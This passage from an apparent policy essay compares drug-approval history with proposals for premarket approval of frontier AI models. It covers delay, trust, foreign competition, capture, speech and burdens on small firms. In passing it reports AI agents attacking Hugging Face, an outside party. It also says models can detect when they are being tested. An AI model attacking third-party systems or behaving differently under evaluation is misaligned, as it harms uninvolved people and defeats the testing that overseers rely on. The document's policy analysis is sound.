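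### Delay

New drugs took much longer to reach Americans after 1962. The average time from a drug's first patent application to its FDA approval rose from 3.5 years in the 1950s to 14 years in the mid-1980s, according to a study that Danzon and Keuffel cite. Most of the economists they review conclude that the 1962 law also caused new drugs to reach the United States later than other countries.

The pharmacologist William Wardell made this case drug by drug, comparing the United States with Britain. British patients could get two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, that suited some people with asthma or heart failure better than the one related drug sold in America, though both turned out to have other side effects. FDA staff told Seidman that a single official had been able to block heart drugs, and that the agency approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972. In 1973 the FDA told senators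 that Americans were not missing any important drug, but the head of its drug bureau withdrew that claim a year later.

The delay later shrank, even though new drugs still needed FDA approval. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. The median approval time for priority drugs, those that meet an unmet medical need, fell from 14.9 months in 1993 to 6.7 months in 2003. Since the 1990s the United States has generally received major new drugs at least as early as Europe.

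The economist Mary Olson estimated that faster review led to 60–84% more reports of serious adverse reactions, but that this harm cancelled out only about 8% of the years of life patients gained from getting drugs sooner. The second estimate is less secure because it relies on another economist's figures for how much new drugs lengthen life.

Delaying even a single product can also cause enormous losses. Mulligan (2021) finds in *Peltzman Revisited* that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, because it helped the whole economy as well as people's health. Mulligan adds that many people turn to unapproved and possibly unsafe treatments while they wait, an effect of delay that most studies leave out.

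### Trust

Approval may also give people a reason to trust a new product, a benefit the formula leaves out. Few doctors have the time or data to judge a drug's trials for themselves, so an expert agency can do it once for everyone. Danzon and Keuffel think this service has become more valuable since 1962, because there are far more drugs and many patients take several at once. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

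Peltzman found that demand for new drugs fell after 1962, although it should have risen if approval made doctors more confident. He blamed the law's limits on what companies could claim for their products. But the thalidomide disaster may have made doctors wary of new drugs, and his figures are not enough to separate that effect from the effect of approval. Approval plausibly creates trust, but there is much less evidence for that than for the claim that it causes delay.

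### The same sums for AI

Nobody can estimate the formula's terms for AI with much confidence. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug regulators know most of the ways a medicine can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can measure how often each occurs. There is no comparable record for frontier models. The formula can still help show which term people disagree about.

The strongest reason for requiring approval before a model's release is that the model can harm people who never used it. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, which was not using them. A drug mainly endangers the patient, who has a strong reason to be careful and usually has a doctor's help. The danger a model poses to strangers gives customers little reason to avoid it, and a developer that caused a catastrophe might be unable to pay for the damage. Customers' caution and lawsuits therefore prevent less of this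 harm, which leaves more for a regulator to prevent.

The strongest argument against a gate is that the tests are weak, which lowers *s*. Models can detect when they are being tested, and clean results provide little evidence about rare failures. Tests can also miss dangers that the testers did not imagine. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of the financial stress tests run before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. After approval, other companies may modify a model, and the regulator may never see the new version.

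Critics expect an AI regulator to reject or delay many beneficial AI systems. Marchand, in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, predicts that cautious officials would block services that could save patients' lives because the services might occasionally give bad information. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a Substack essay, argues that delaying one frontier model could slow progress across the economy and so do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease.

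That could be true of an exceptional model, but a delay deprives people only of the improvement over what they already have. A patient with a disease that has no existing treatment may have nothing to take while the FDA deliberates, whereas a programmer whose new model arrives three months late can keep using the old one.

Rapid progress does make each month of delay more harmful. If a better model replaces each one after six months, a three-month review uses up half of its useful life. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, contrasts development cycles measured in months with the five to nine years that safety reviews of new aircraft take. The aircraft figure is a poor forecast for AI reviews because *Certified Safe* would have officials do much of their work while a model is still training. But even a short review would matter more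 for a model than for a drug that stays useful for decades.

Four versions of the calculation show how much the result depends on these assumptions. Each row after the first keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Harm prevented | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| The original figures | 10 | 9.8 |
| The review catches a quarter of harmful models (*s* = 0.25) | 5 | 9.8 |
| Each harmful model does five times as much harm (*H* = 5,000) | 25 | 9.8 |
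| The review uses up half of each model's useful life (*D* = 25) | 25 | 29.4 |

Someone who believes a model could cause a catastrophe can set *H* so high that even a very poor review seems worthwhile. The same reasoning would justify almost any restriction on almost any technology. Carpenter and Ezell warn against this reasoning and say that a regulator who imagines the worst outcome must also consider how people would respond to it.

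### Foreign competition

Foreign developers affect both sides of the formula. If review delays an American model, customers may turn to a foreign one, which adds to the cost of delay. If a foreign company publishes an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability, blocking the American model prevents little harm. Castro compares this to the debate over encrypted messaging, where restrictions on mainstream American services would not stop determined criminals from finding the same technology elsewhere.

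Congress could reduce the disadvantage by requiring approval for any model sold in the United States, including those made abroad. The FDA already treats foreign drugs this way, and the EU's AI Act applies to American developers. But a sales rule would not stop people from downloading open-weight models, so Castro's argument is strongest when those models are nearly as capable as the one under review.

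Premarket approval can at least delay dangerous AI capabilities if the developers it doesn't cover are some months behind. Castro wants the government to respond to AI hacking by repairing insecure software, which takes time, so a few months' delay might help.

### Capture, politics, speech and small firms

Londoño expects AI companies to capture any agency that vets their models. The AI Now Institute is more sympathetic to approval but accepts that capture is a danger.

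The evidence on whether the drug industry controls the FDA is mixed. G. Kirk Raab, who became president of the biotechnology company Genentech in 1985, said of the agency that "they own you body and soul", according to Reason, which does not suggest that companies controlled it. But a federal investigation in 1977 found that FDA leaders had improperly pushed aside reviewers who were tough on drug companies. The investigators concluded that the leaders had acted on their own beliefs and that the industry did not control them.

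Defenders of approval reply that companies cooperate because the regulator controls sales. The AI Now Institute argues that fines have become little more than a budget line for the largest technology firms. A company cannot budget in the same way for being barred from selling a product, and it will need the regulator's approval again for its next one. This is a good answer to the fear that the agency would be weak, but it is less reassuring if the agency has to learn most of what it knows from a handful of developers.

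Castro's main political objection is that requiring companies to get permission to release a model turns technical decisions into political ones. Castro argues that Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War in early 2026 would have gone very differently if officials could have held up all of the company's new models. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 off the market even though no law required approval, so politicians can evidently interfere either way. Even Londoño concedes that a process set by Congress would come with published reasons and a right of appeal.

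Political pressure might also push an AI regulator towards approving too much. A developer with a finished model, large investors and millions of waiting customers would be much harder to ignore than the patients whom the FDA kept waiting for drugs in the early 1970s, who mostly went unnoticed.

The speech objection is that AI models produce information, so requiring approval for them resembles licensing a newspaper. Castro notes that the United States has long rejected government approval before publication and instead punishes fraud, defamation and other harms afterwards. Even the narrow rule that former national security officials must submit their books for review has caused years of disputes. Londoño adds that a government would be especially tempted to retaliate against a product that people use to express themselves.

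The risk of censorship depends on what the regulator examines. Americans have good reason to fear giving an official the power to judge a model's answers about elections. Testing whether an agent breaks into other people's computers is much further from censorship, because a break-in is an action that the regulator can detect without reading the model's opinions. Testing whether a chatbot explains how to make a weapon falls somewhere in between. Approval would therefore be easier to defend if the law limited the regulator to a short list of dangerous abilities.

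Approval may also favour large companies. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that they can afford lawyers and survive a delayed launch, while startups, universities and open-source developers often cannot. Drug history partly supports this. Danzon and Keuffel explain that some costs of approval are the same however few people need the drug, which discourages companies from developing drugs for rare diseases. In 1983 Congress responded with tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales for such drugs. Before 1992 a company's characteristics also affected how long its reviews took, but this stopped after the FDA hired more reviewers. Congress later cut the fees for smaller firms.

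For AI, the usual reply is that only a few wealthy companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a computing threshold would exempt nearly everyone else. Carpenter and Ezell think having few large developers would also make approval easier to run. But they acknowledge that cheaper training, or better ways of modifying existing models, could mean that many smaller organisations need approval but lack the staff to comply. A regulator would then have to choose between burdening them and leaving some capable models unexamined.
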